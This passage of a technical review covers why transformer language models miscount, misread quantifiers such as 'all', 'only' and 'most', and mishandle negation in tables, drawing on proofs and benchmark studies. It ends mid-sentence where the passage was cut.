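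When a model has fewer dimensions (d) than tokens in its vocabulary (m), some token directions must overlap, so the entries in the histogram interfere with one another. If m is at least twice d, the histogram method's error on some inputs grows at least in proportion to √n, where n is the input length. Attention can instead concentrate on the k matching tokens, which yields 1/k. The MLP must then convert 1/k to k, and Yehudai and colleagues prove that the number of neurons this requires grows in proportion to n.

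They also prove a limit for transformers with any number of layers. For some input of N + 1 tokens,

error ≥ N/2 − (H K₁ K₂)ᴸ R / (m^(1/d) − 1)

Here L is the number of layers and H the number of heads. K₁ limits the size of the attention weights that produce the values, K₂ limits how sharply the MLP can respond to small changes, and R is the greatest length of a token vector. If m grows while everything else stays fixed, the subtracted term shrinks and the guaranteed error approaches N/2. The proof shows that two tokens must have very similar vectors, and that a network with these limits can't respond differently enough to them.

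The limit is weak for models of realistic size. For a model with 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, m^(1/d) − 1 is about 0.003. Even if (H K₁ K₂)ᴸ R were only 1, the formula would guarantee an error only for sequences of more than about 700 tokens. If H K₁ K₂ were 2 in a model with 32 layers, the factor would be about 4 billion, and the formula would not guarantee an error on any ordinary table. The theorem implies that some part of a model must grow with the vocabulary and the input, so it doesn't rule out counting by large models.

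A separate proof concerns counting how often the most frequent token occurs, but it covers only a single layer. That layer must carry enough information to tell whether any token occurs twice. "The club faced four different opponents" requires the same check, because the model has to notice that Leeds appears twice. This might help explain why GPT-2 did worse on "unique" than on ordinary counts, but the proof itself does not apply there because GPT-2 had many layers and the tables were short.

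*The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) gives a more favourable result, proving that transformers can express any condition built from polynomial inequalities between token counts. These include simple conditions, such as "more than half the rows match", and conditions that multiply counts together. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

Yehudai and colleagues tested this by training small transformers with 16, 32 or 64 dimensions. Errors rose as the number of different tokens increased, until the models did no better than always guessing the average count. More dimensions delayed the decline. Models trained on sequences of 50 tokens also failed on longer ones. Training matters a great deal even when the basic design is the same. Among four pretrained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5 counted far better than Llama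 3.2 and Gemma 2, having seen much more code, mathematics or synthetic logic data.

Barbero and colleagues identify another obstacle, which they call representational collapse. They compare a sequence with a copy that repeats the last token once more. As the sequences grow longer, their final vectors become arbitrarily similar, and eventually they are stored as identical numbers. The proof assumes that information about position fades to zero with distance. In Gemma 7B, the difference between the vectors came close to the limit of numerical precision after about 50 repeated 1s. It shrank more slowly with varied digits, which suggests that a table with different rows should suffer less than a string of identical symbols.

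Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 to count 1s, add up 1 + 1 + … + 1 and count how often a word occurred. Its answers got rapidly worse as the sequences grew, and "100" was by far its most common answer. This pattern looks more like guessing from rough size than counting.

### How far models can count

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, measured how many items each of 205 models can count. They showed each model a sequence such as "a, a, a, a" and asked for the number of items, starting with one item and adding one each time. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not. The estimate uses the whole series of answers, so an isolated mistake does not end the measurement.

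Every model with a clear result eventually lost count. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627, although the tests allowed up to 3,000. Claude Fable 5, a leading model of 2026, reached 317, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 96. Median capacity rose 1.6-fold across release years, while the amount of text models could accept grew about 80-fold.

Dai and Fan barred the models from using tools in these tests, so the figures don't measure how well models count when they can run code. A one-line program could count a sequence of any of these lengths, provided the model copied the sequence into it correctly. But in a separate test of copying such a sequence exactly, two models both began to make mistakes after a few hundred items.

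Capacity also depends on the symbol and on what separates the items. The table shows six of the 16 models in this comparison.

| Model | "a" with commas | "α" with commas | "a" with spaces | "a" with section signs (§) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning off | 370 | 96 | 141 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 289 | 217 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 189 | 177 | 125 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reasoning on | 89 | 84 | 42 | 19 |
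| Llama 3.3 70B | 28 | 41 | 11 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 12 | 8 | 11 | 10 |

How far a model can count depends on the symbol, which would not be true of a general counter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 loses almost nine-tenths of its capacity when section signs replace commas, and Llama 4 Maverick could count "a" up to 55 but "aa" only up to 5. The choice of model accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale) and the format for only 6 per cent, because the models differed so widely. A single measurement can be off by 20 to 30 per cent, so small differences in the table mean little.

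Dai and Fan also compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, even though reasoning used 224 times as many output tokens in the median pair. Some models gained or lost a lot. The output limit does not explain the result. When they quadrupled the limit for the 16 reasoning models that had run out of tokens, the median difference rose only from zero to one item.

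Identical items may be especially hard to count through reasoning. A model can write "20 so far", but nothing in the sequence marks which "a" was the twentieth. In a table, it can write "July, York" next to a running total and use that label to find its place again. The lack of a gain from reasoning on identical items therefore doesn't necessarily apply to tables.

In another respect, the test is easier than counting in a table, because the model has to count every item. To find how many matches drew more than 10,000 spectators, a model must also decide which rows qualify. Dai and Fan tested six open models on counting a target symbol mixed with others, and the models had to answer immediately. Accuracy fell to between 10 and 48 per cent, even though the same models could count far more items when the items were identical.

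### How small errors add up

One possible explanation for the limits is that small errors accumulate over the items, as they can over the digits of a sum. If a model handles each item wrongly with probability e, independently of the others, it handles all n items correctly with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

The table applies this to error rates of 1 and 0.1 per cent. A count can also be right by accident, if the model misses one matching row and includes one that doesn't match. The third column allows for this, assuming that half the rows match, or three in the five-row table.

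| Rows | All rows right, 1% error rate | Count right, 1% error rate | All rows right, 0.1% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 61% | 64% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 47% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 18% | 61% |

Errors seldom cancel out in a total, because the attendance figure that the model leaves out would have to equal the one it wrongly includes. Accuracy that seems excellent for a single row is therefore far too low for a long column. To get a total over 100 rows right 95 per cent of the time, the model could make a mistake on only about one row in 2,000.

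However, independent errors do not explain counting capacity. Under the formula, a model that handles all the items correctly half the time at a length of 50 would be right 80 per cent of the time at 16 items and 20 per cent at 116. This decline spans 100 items, or twice the capacity. In the models that Dai and Fan measured repeatedly, the same decline typically spanned only a tenth of the capacity. The models counted reliably almost up to a certain length, near which something seems to break.

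The wrong answers support this. In one test, Gemini 3.7 Flash made 47 errors beyond its limit, and 32 of them were exactly 100 too low. The last digit was usually right even when the count was wrong. Errors of 100 remained common when the researchers had the model write its answer in words or as separate digits, so the model had lost the hundred before it wrote the final answer, perhaps while reasoning.

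### Errors in short lists

Tables often have far fewer than 50 rows, but weaker models also miscount short lists. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven older open models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items and told them to reply with only a number. Some lists contained common English words, and others rare words, words in other languages or random strings of consonants and digits.

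| Model | Accuracy, common words | Accuracy, random strings | Typical error with common words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86% | 93% | A number that is too high |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | 92% | A nearby even number |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58% | 77% | A nearby even number |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 45% | 70% | A nearby even number |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 54% | A number that is too low |
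| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 46% | A nearby even number |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 45% | One of a few mid-sized numbers |

Every model did better on random strings, even though they took about four times as many tokens per item in the longest lists. Splitting items into more tokens therefore does not by itself make counting harder. The random strings may have been easier to tell apart, so the test does not rule out every explanation based on tokens.

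The preference for even numbers was sometimes extreme. Qwen 2.5 32B correctly counted every list of ten common words but only 5 per cent of the lists of eleven, which it tended to count as 12. It did well again at some longer lengths, so a gradual loss of attention as lists grow can't explain this pattern.

Ait Hou and colleagues then used linear probes to look for the true count in the models' hidden states. When a model gave a wrong answer, the probes still recovered the true count in 85 to 96 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Probes trained on shuffled counts were right only about 7 per cent of the time. Probes trained to recover the wrong number the model wrote succeeded in only 40 to 76 per cent of cases.

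The failure largely disappeared when the models had to list the items before giving the count. Qwen 2.5 32B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 32B then gave the right count for 97 to 100 per cent of the lists of 10 to 15 items. The items were visible and mostly different, so the models could write them out one by one.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, tested five small models on even simpler lists. Asked to count ten repetitions of "apple", Llama 3.2 1B answered 8 and the 3B version answered 14. Qwen 2.5 1.5B also answered 8, while the 3B and 7B versions were correct. When commas separated the words, Llama 3B and Qwen 1.5B counted correctly.

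A probe could read the number of repetitions from the hidden states of all five models. In the three that failed, Venkatesh traced the wrong answer to MLP blocks near the end of the network. Switching off the main block in the smaller Llama did not correct the error. For 12 or 15 items, the answer changed from 8 to 16, and for ten it stayed at 8. Replacing the main block's output in the larger Llama with its average from other prompts worked better, giving 9 for nine items and 11 for eleven, but also 11 for ten. The block clearly affects the answer, but it doesn't simply suppress a correct count that the model would otherwise output.

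### What a probe can prove

A successful probe proves that the hidden state contains the count, at least for inputs like those in the test, but the model may not use it, as with comparisons of numbers. Dai and Fan changed the count that a probe can read at the last position of the prompt in six open models, and the answers almost never changed. In three of the models, changing it at all the item positions halfway through the network did alter the answer. This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe that those models use the count, because it shows the effect of changing it.

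The probe may also be detecting something correlated with the count, such as the position of the last token. All the items in Venkatesh's main test were the same, so the count equalled the length of the list. When Venkatesh replaced the fifth of ten apples with a banana, all five models gave the wrong number of apples. Qwen 2.5 3B still answered 10, as if it were giving the length of the list.

In Dai and Fan's sequences of mixed symbols, the count can vary separately from the length. Probes could recover each independently, so the hidden states contained more than length. The probes came within one of the right count more often than the models answered exactly right, but they were exactly right more often than the model in only three of the six models. A rough internal count would be enough to explain these results, without assuming that the models hold a precise count and fail to output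 it.

Being able to read a count from a model's internal state also doesn't show that the model can count in general. Ait Hou and colleagues trained a probe on lists of 3 to 10 items and tested it on lists of 11 to 15. It was never right, and its average estimate for each longer length was about 10. The results for wrong answers still make it unlikely that the models just missed some items. They also place much of the problem between the internal count and the written number, though not at the same point in every model. A change to a late MLP block corrected 20 to 25 per cent of the errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models but only about 6 per cent in Gemma. When applied to all the lists in Qwen 2.5 32B, the change corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct ones wrong.

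### Totals over long texts

Real questions about a collection often require both reading and counting. The benchmark *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests this combination on inputs of thousands to millions of tokens. One half of the benchmark uses short texts from ten existing datasets, such as text messages that are either spam or genuine. A model might have to report how many messages are spam, which label is most common for a given user, or how the proportions changed after a given date. To answer, it must label each text and then combine the labels.

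The other half uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons. The questions cover things like the number of dice rolls in an episode, and the answers come from statistics that fans compiled by hand. An episode has about 55,000 tokens. The relevant moments are scattered through long conversations, so a model can't simply go through a list.

Numeric answers receive partial credit. The score is 0.75 raised to the power of the error, so an answer off by one earns 0.75 and an answer off by five earns 0.24. Non-numeric answers must match exactly. The averages below are therefore not percentages of correct answers.

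| Model | Short texts, 8,000 tokens | Short texts, 32,000 | Short texts, 128,000 | One episode, 55,000 | Three episodes, 175,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 | 60.0 | 47.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |
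| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 11.9 | 47.9 | 20.8 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which were added in an update, date from late 2025, so the strongest models of December 2026 may do considerably better. At 128,000 tokens, enough for more than 2,000 text messages, only Gemini 3 Pro scored above 50, with 62.4. If a model mislabelled one message in 1,000, it would label all 2,000 correctly only 14 per cent of the time.

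Most of the difficulty lay in finding the relevant entries and combining them, rather than in labelling them. When Bertsch and colleagues put the correct label beside every text, the scores of four models rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points. If labelling errors had accumulated, the gains should have been larger for longer inputs, but they were not consistently so.

Some low scores reflect missing answers. Given 256,000 tokens of short texts, Gemini 3 Pro returned no answer to 45 per cent of the questions because its reasoning exceeded the output limit. GPT-5.2 often declined the task as impossible or impractical. It attempted only 32 per cent of the questions at that length and got 53 per cent of those right, whereas GPT-5 attempted 83 per cent and got 45 per cent right. GPT-5.2's lower overall score therefore does not show that it was worse at combining information.

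A higher reasoning setting improved GPT-5 nano's results on shorter inputs but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens. Bertsch and colleagues suspect that the model can write out a label for every text only while it has enough room left. For the same input length, Gemini 3 Pro was less often correct when its chain of thought was longer, perhaps because harder questions led to longer reasoning.

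## Only, all, most and not

A model can usually write a claim with "all" or "only" without stating a calculated number, but the claim's truth can depend on every row of the table. One more matching row can make an "only" claim false, even if the row it names is unchanged.

### Checking a claim row by row

To judge such a claim, a model has to decide whether each row has the property, then combine the answers as the operator requires.

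| Claim | March | April | May | June | July | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the matches drew more than 8,000 spectators. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | False |
| Only the Hull match drew fewer than 9,000. | No | No | Yes | No | No | True |
| Most of the matches drew more than 10,000. | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | True |
| The Derby match did not draw the largest crowd. | No | No | No | Yes | No | True |

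A single counterexample makes an "all" claim false. Someone reading down the table can reject the first claim at the May row, but would have to read to the last row to confirm an "all" claim.

"Only" also means that no other row fits the description, so the claim about Hull would become false if the club then played Luton in August in front of 6,500 people.

What "only" excludes can also depend on emphasis. If a club played Leeds in March and June, and no other team in June, then "The club only played LEEDS in June" is true but "The club only played Leeds in JUNE" is false. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) tests this contrast with 52 pairs of sentences, including one about a pub that only serves DRINKS at the bar or only serves drinks at the BAR. Ordinary text rarely marks the emphasis, so a generator and a verifier may interpret the same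 sentence differently.

To use "most" correctly, a generator has to count the matches that fit the claim and check that they make up more than half of the total. A sixth match with 9,000 spectators would make the claim false, because only three of the six matches would fit it, which is exactly half.

"Not" reverses a claim that the model must first evaluate. The sentence "Derby did not draw the largest crowd" is true, but a model that mistakes Derby's crowd for the largest will judge it false. The position of "not" also matters. "Not all the matches drew more than 10,000" is true if even one match drew 10,000 or fewer, whereas "none of the matches drew more than 10,000" is true only if every match did.

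A negated claim may also depend on what a missing row means. When a table lists no home matches in August, "The club did not play at home in August" is true if the table covers the whole year, but otherwise it could be false. Default negation means treating a claim as false when it cannot be derived. *Not What You Meant* (2026) introduced a benchmark that tests whether models apply the reading of default negation they are told to use.

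### How much one row can change

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) compares tasks by their average sensitivity. For a claim about a table, this is the average number of single-row changes that would flip the claim between true and false.

Write 1 for each row that meets the condition and 0 for each row that does not. Five rows then have 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns. If s(x) is the number of rows in pattern x whose change, one at a time, would flip the claim, the average sensitivity for n rows is

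(1/2ⁿ) × Σ s(x)

where the sum runs over all the patterns. For "all", changing any of the five rows in 11111 makes the claim false, which gives five flips. Each of the five patterns with a single 0 has one change that makes the claim true, which gives another five. The other 26 patterns have none, so the average is 10/32, or 0.31.

For "exactly one", the five patterns with a single 1 contribute 25 flips, the pattern 00000 contributes five, and the ten patterns with two 1s contribute 20. The average is 50/32, or 1.56. For a majority, only the ten patterns with two 1s and the ten with three contribute flips. Three changes flip the claim in each of these patterns, so the average is 60/32, or 1.88. Changing any row switches the count between odd and even, so the average for odd or even is 5.

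| Claim | Average, 5 rows | Average, 15 rows | Average over true cases only, 5 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.31 | 0.001 | 5 |
| Only one named row | 0.31 | 0.001 | 5 |
| Exactly one, whichever it is | 1.56 | 0.014 | 5 |
| Majority | 1.88 | 3.14 | 1.88 |
| The count is even | 5 | 15 | 5 |

"Not" leaves these averages unchanged, because changing a row that flips a claim also flips its negation. "All" has a low average because it is false for almost every random pattern, and changing one row rarely makes it true. But a text generator is supposed to write true sentences, and when an "all" claim is true, changing any single row could make it false. "All" and "only" therefore rank above "most" in the last column.

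### Why sensitive functions are hard for transformers

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that a transformer of fixed size cannot reliably tell odd counts from even ones as its input grows without limit. One version of the proof assumes hard attention, in which each attention head reads only the position with the highest score. In that case, fixing the values of a small share of the symbols can capture nearly all the attention. The output then depends on a limited number of the remaining symbols, no matter how long the input is, while the correct answer depends on all of them.

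The other version covers the softmax attention of real models. If every attention score lies between −A and A, no position among n can receive a weight greater than

e^A / (e^A + (n − 1)e^−A)

With A = 1, one row out of five can receive up to 65 per cent of the weight, but one row out of 101 can receive no more than about 7 per cent. The effect of changing one symbol on the final vector therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the input length. On long inputs, the network gives almost the same output for an odd count as for an even one.

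The hard-attention proof does not apply to "all". A single head can attend to a counterexample if there is one, and the model then rejects the claim. "Only the Hull match" could be checked the same way, with one head for the Hull row and another for exceptions.

Hahn's result also applies to repeated negation, because whether a chain of "nots" cancels out depends on whether their number is odd or even. Table descriptions seldom contain such chains, though, and Hahn points out that for any maximum input length one can build a transformer that makes no mistakes, so the proof is weak evidence about tables with five or even 50 rows.

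The 1/n argument is also too broad, because it suggests that transformers should have trouble reporting the first symbol of a long input, which they learn to do easily. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak showed that a transformer can even represent the odd-or-even function if it uses layer normalisation, a step that rescales each vector and can magnify small differences. Ordinary training did not produce their solution.

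Hahn and Rofin explain why. They proved that a transformer that computes a highly sensitive function is brittle, meaning that tiny random changes to its parameters change its answers. For a yes-or-no function and very long inputs, the expected squared change in the output is at least

average sensitivity / n

minus a term that becomes negligible in wide networks. For odd-or-even the ratio is 1, however long the input. For a majority, average sensitivity grows only in proportion to √n, so the ratio shrinks towards zero and the theorem predicts no such problem. Training adjusts parameters in small steps, and a solution that works only at one exact setting is hard to reach.

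To test this, Hahn and Rofin trained small transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 symbols. Brittleness rose steadily with length on the odd-or-even task, but on the majority task it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In another experiment, they trained models on some of the answers for random yes-or-no functions of ten symbols and let the models fill in the rest. The resulting functions were less sensitive than the real ones, so transformers seem to learn rules more readily when single symbols matter less. When a model wrote out the running odd-or-even result after each symbol, brittleness stayed low even at lengths of about 300.

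The theorem describes the limit of very long inputs, and it concerns encoders without the causal mask that most text generators use.

Sensitivity alone does not predict which operators cause trouble in table tasks. "Most" has a higher average sensitivity than "only", yet the larger models in Trigg's 2026 tests did slightly better on majority claims when they ran logical forms. Sensitivity is also calculated from rows already marked yes or no, while a model must first read the cells, understand the operator and often choose the claim itself.

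### Finding a true "only"

Whether a model has to choose its own claim probably matters most for "only". In 2020, GPT-2 had to find its own claims and did much worse on "only" than on superlatives. Later models that are given a logical form do about equally well on both.

A model given the sentence "Only the Hull match drew fewer than 9,000" has to check the Hull row and look for an exception. In Logic2Text, Chen and colleagues make the task easier still by supplying logical forms, so the model just has to put a true claim into words and keep the "only".

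Without a form, the model must find a condition that exactly one row meets. "Only the Hull match drew fewer than" needs a number above 7,000 and no higher than 9,800. "Only the June match drew more than" needs one that is at least 11,000 but below 12,000. To choose a number in the right range, the model must identify the two lowest or two highest attendances, while a superlative needs only the lowest or highest. For names, the model must check for repeats. "Only the July match was against York" is true, but the same claim about March and Leeds is false because another match was also against Leeds.

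Word order adds to the difficulty. Once a model has written "Only the Derby match drew more than", no number can make the sentence true, because two other matches had larger crowds than the Derby match. Chen and colleagues describe this general problem in the LogicNLG paper as a mismatch between the order of the sentence and the order of the logic.

*Improving Logical-Level Natural Language Generation with Topic-Conditioned Data Augmentation* (2021) gave a small GPT-2 model logical forms specifying the claims to express about the LogicNLG tables, and the results improved substantially. But the forms were derived from the human-written sentences, including the test sentences, so they revealed much of the expected answer. The study gives no separate result for "only". The drop in Trigg's scores for "only" without a logical form is more direct evidence, though it depends on unreliable verifiers.

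### Repeating the answer under "not"

Research on negation has mostly used factual questions. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) inserted "not" or a similar word into fill-in-the-blank sentences. The larger version of BERT completed both "Birds can …" and "Birds cannot …" with "fly". Adding the negation left its first choice unchanged for 31 per cent of the common-sense sentences. An older model, ELMo, kept its first choice for 89 per cent of one group of factual sentences.

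They also trained BERT from scratch on a set of artificial sentences, half of them negated. It correctly completed 90 per cent of the sentences it had seen but only 20 per cent of new ones. After further training on sentences labelled true or false, it classified every new sentence correctly. So BERT could learn the effect of "not" in this simple setting, but training it to predict missing words was not enough.

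*Language models are not naysayers* (2023) tested GPT-3 and other models of the time. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), that study found that larger models could be even less sensitive to negation, and that only training them to follow instructions helped. In the 2026 paper's own tests, accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the same negation was a prefix, as in "unsold", or the word "not". The logic is identical in both cases, so the difference must come from how models process the words.

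The problem persists in models from 2026. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built 105,048 pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". Among the original questions a model answered correctly, they measured how often it gave the same answer to the negated version.

| Model | Original questions answered correctly | Same answer under negation |
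|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33% | 61% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45% | 37% |

These rates may exaggerate the logical weakness, because people seldom ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a model might reasonably read the "not" as a typo. But the test is also lenient, since it counts any changed answer as a success, even a false one. In the match table, June is a correct answer to "Which match drew more than 10,000 spectators?" If adding "not" made a model switch to Derby, the test would count that as a success, though the answer would be wrong because Derby drew 10,200.

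Gemma 3 12B seems to handle "not" by weakening the original answer and strengthening another, rather than by working out the original answer and then ruling it out. Yoon and colleagues found attention heads in the model that retrieve less of the original answer when the question contains a negation. Other heads keep the answer's type, such as a city, and certain neurons raise the score of a default replacement, such as Paris.

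The same changes occurred in the failures but were smaller. One head's attention to the words that identify the answer fell from 36 to 9 per cent when the model switched answers, but only from 38 to 17 per cent when it repeated its original answer. Doubling the effect of negation on 256 selected neurons changed the answer in about 41 per cent of the failed cases, so these neurons influence the outcome. Models also repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it, or when it was the answer they most often gave as a replacement.

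Yoon and colleagues then trained Gemma 3 12B to shift further away from answers in which it was more confident. The share of changed answers rose from 58 to 97 per cent on the kind of question used in training, and from 47 to 85 per cent on the other five kinds. The model lost little general ability. Ordinary training on example answers raised the share about as much, but mostly by teaching the model a few stock replies. After that training, about 92 per cent of its answers within a typical category were identical on the kind of question used in training.

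### Misread operators and misread rows

A wrong verdict on "most" can come from misreading either the operator or the table. Asking for the count as well as the verdict helps to show which was misread. For "Most of the matches drew more than 10,000 spectators", the correct count is three and the correct verdict is true.

| Count given | Verdict given | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | False | The model misread "most", perhaps requiring at least four |
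| 2 | False | The model missed a row but applied "most" correctly |
| 4 | True | The model included a wrong row, but the verdict is still right |

This diagnosis isn't certain, since the count a model reports may not be the one it used to reach its verdict. A cleaner method is to put the counts in the question. In a typical text from *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (Padmanabhan, Song and Misra, 2026), the model reads that there are 20 blocks on a table and that 20 of them are red, then answers whether all the blocks are red, so it has no rows to check.

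Many of the ten small models in the study still answered "no", often scoring at or below chance on these questions. They were nearly perfect when the text said that only 12 of the 20 blocks were red. Those high scores are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem, because a model that always answers "no" to "all" and "yes" to "some" would be right on five of the study's six question types, failing only when every item matches. Qwen3-VL 4B and 8B were nearly perfect on every type, so even small models can learn to distinguish "all" from "some".

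Padmanabhan and colleagues also asked the questions about pictures, without stating any counts. Several models that had correctly rejected false "all" claims in text accepted some false ones about the pictures, which suggests that they had trouble with the objects in the pictures rather than with the word "all".

*Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) explains that "some" can mean either "some and possibly all" or "some but not all". If every match drew at least 7,000 spectators, "Some of the matches drew at least 7,000 spectators" is true under the first reading and false under the second. A model and a judge could therefore label the sentence differently even when their readings of every row match.

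Eida and colleagues had four open models write 20 claims about each of 100 artificial tables with 15 rows, using words such as "all", "some", "no" and "most". Each model also wrote the programs that checked its claims. People then checked the claims for 30 tables per model.

| Model | Claims true according to the programs | Claims true according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 56% |
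| Llama 3.1 70B | 71% | 75% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 87% | 92% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94% | 97% |

Almost all the claims, even those by Llama 3.1 8B, referred to columns and values that were in the tables, so that model's false claims did not come from inventing data. The study does not report accuracy for each operator. Each model also generated its own claims, and gpt-oss-20b used "all" more, so the scores do not compare the models on equal tasks.

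The checking programs provide clearer evidence of misread operators, because the models wrote them without seeing the cell values and so could not have misread the rows. Some programs treated "most" as "all" and rejected the claim as soon as they found one row that did not fit. Others treated "at least one" as "all", or rejected an "X or Y" claim because one of the two conditions failed. Most of these errors came from Llama 3.1 8B.

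In 172 of the 211 cases where a program and the human judges disagreed, the program rejected a true claim. Misreading "most" as "all" produces this kind of error. Other programs selected the right rows but returned the wrong verdict, and in at least eight cases the program reported no violating rows but still marked the claim false.

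## Written steps and programs

In "The York match drew 800 more spectators than the Derby match", the 800 is the difference between 11,000 and 10,200. A person would choose the two matches, look up their attendances and subtract. A model that writes from left to right has to produce the 800 before it has named Derby. To address this, the model can write out the calculation before the sentence, or a program can do the calculation instead.

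### The number before the name

Chen and colleagues describe this mismatch in the LogicNLG paper, using a medal table in which Colombia has three silver medals and Canada has one. In "Colombia won 2 more silver medals than Canada", the 2 depends on "more", "silver" and "Canada" but comes before all of them.

The model can still write a true sentence. After "The York match drew", it can write "800 more than the Derby match", "1,200 more than the March match against Leeds", "4,000 more than the Hull match" or "1,000 fewer than the June match". Any other number makes the comparison false. To do better than guess, the model has to choose a match for comparison and subtract internally before it writes the number. It can avoid this problem by stating both attendances before the difference, as in "The Derby match drew 10,200 and the York match 11,000, which is 800 more".

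Coarse-to-fine generation, the remedy in the LogicNLG paper, only partly corrects the order. To prepare the training data, a program copies each human-written sentence and replaces the names and numbers with blanks, as in "The [blank] match drew [blank] more spectators than the [blank] match". The model learns to write this template first and then the full sentence, so it can already draw on "more" and "than" when it writes "York". It can also adjust the other words as it fills the blanks, which avoids the grammatical errors of older systems with fixed slots. But the template contains no values, so the model still has to write 800 before Derby. Chen and colleagues call the method an "imperfect remedy".

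The gains were small. For the medium-sized GPT-2, NLI-Acc rose from 74.6 to 76.4 and Adv-Acc from 64.3 to 66.0. The small version gained slightly more, with NLI-Acc rising from 68.7 to 72.2 and Adv-Acc from 62.3 to 64.9. SP-Acc rose by only 0.6 points for both models. Chen and colleagues consider SP-Acc more sensitive to wrong numbers and NLI-Acc more sensitive to errors of meaning, so the template probably improved word choice more than arithmetic.

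### A running total

A chain of thought puts the whole calculation before the sentence. For the average attendance, a model could write one line per match:

| Match | Addition | Total so far | Matches so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, Leeds | 0 + 9,800 | 9,800 | 1 |
| April, Derby | 9,800 + 10,200 | 20,000 | 2 |
| May, Hull | 20,000 + 7,000 | 27,000 | 3 |
| June, Leeds | 27,000 + 12,000 | 39,000 | 4 |
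| July, York | 39,000 + 11,000 | 50,000 | 5 |

It then divides 50,000 by 5 and can write "The average attendance was 10,000."

On each line, the model has to copy one attendance, add two numbers and raise the count by one. The text stores the total and the count, so the network doesn't have to recover them from an average over all the rows. The month and opponent mark the model's place in the table. Adding two numbers at a time also keeps the carries small.

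Writing out the steps also lets the model do more computation in sequence. A model with 32 layers has to compute an immediate answer in one pass through its layers. If the five lines take 100 tokens, the answer can depend on a chain of 100 passes, or 3,200 layers.

The drawback is that each line depends on the ones before it. If the model writes 19,000 instead of 20,000 in the April line, every later total is 1,000 too low and the average is 9,800, which looks believable because it is also the March attendance. If the model leaves out July, it correctly divides 39,000 by 4 to get 9,750, but the average is wrong because a row is missing.

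### What the proofs cover

*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proved that written steps can make an otherwise impossible task possible. One of its tasks is to evaluate expressions with nested brackets, such as 7 × (2 + (3 − 1)). The arithmetic is modulo a prime number, so results wrap around like hours on a clock and every number can be a single token.

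Their proof concerns transformers with a fixed number of layers that store each value in a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the input length. The network's width may grow at most polynomially with n. Every such model has some input length at which it can't directly answer all the expressions correctly. Yet a transformer with five layers, five attention heads per layer and a width that doesn't depend on n can solve every expression if it writes out one operation at a time. In this transformer, attention copies or averages values from earlier positions, and the MLP multiplies, selects and looks up results. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's "effective depth", which grows with the number of written steps.

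The impossibility result assumes that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different, as most complexity theorists believe. TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of layers and gates that can take majorities. NC¹ circuits have simpler gates, but their number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the input length. Nested brackets are hard because the outer operations depend on the results of the inner ones, which limits how much the network can do in parallel.

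A column of attendances has no such nesting. Circuits in TC⁰ can count, take a majority, add up a column and divide the result, so this theorem doesn't rule out computing an average in a single pass. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a related result that a single pass of a transformer with this precision can compute only what is expressible in first-order logic with majority quantifiers, where "all", "some" and "most" are the basic quantifiers.

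Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the power of a transformer depends on the number of steps it writes. If t(n) is the number of steps for an input of length n, their main result is

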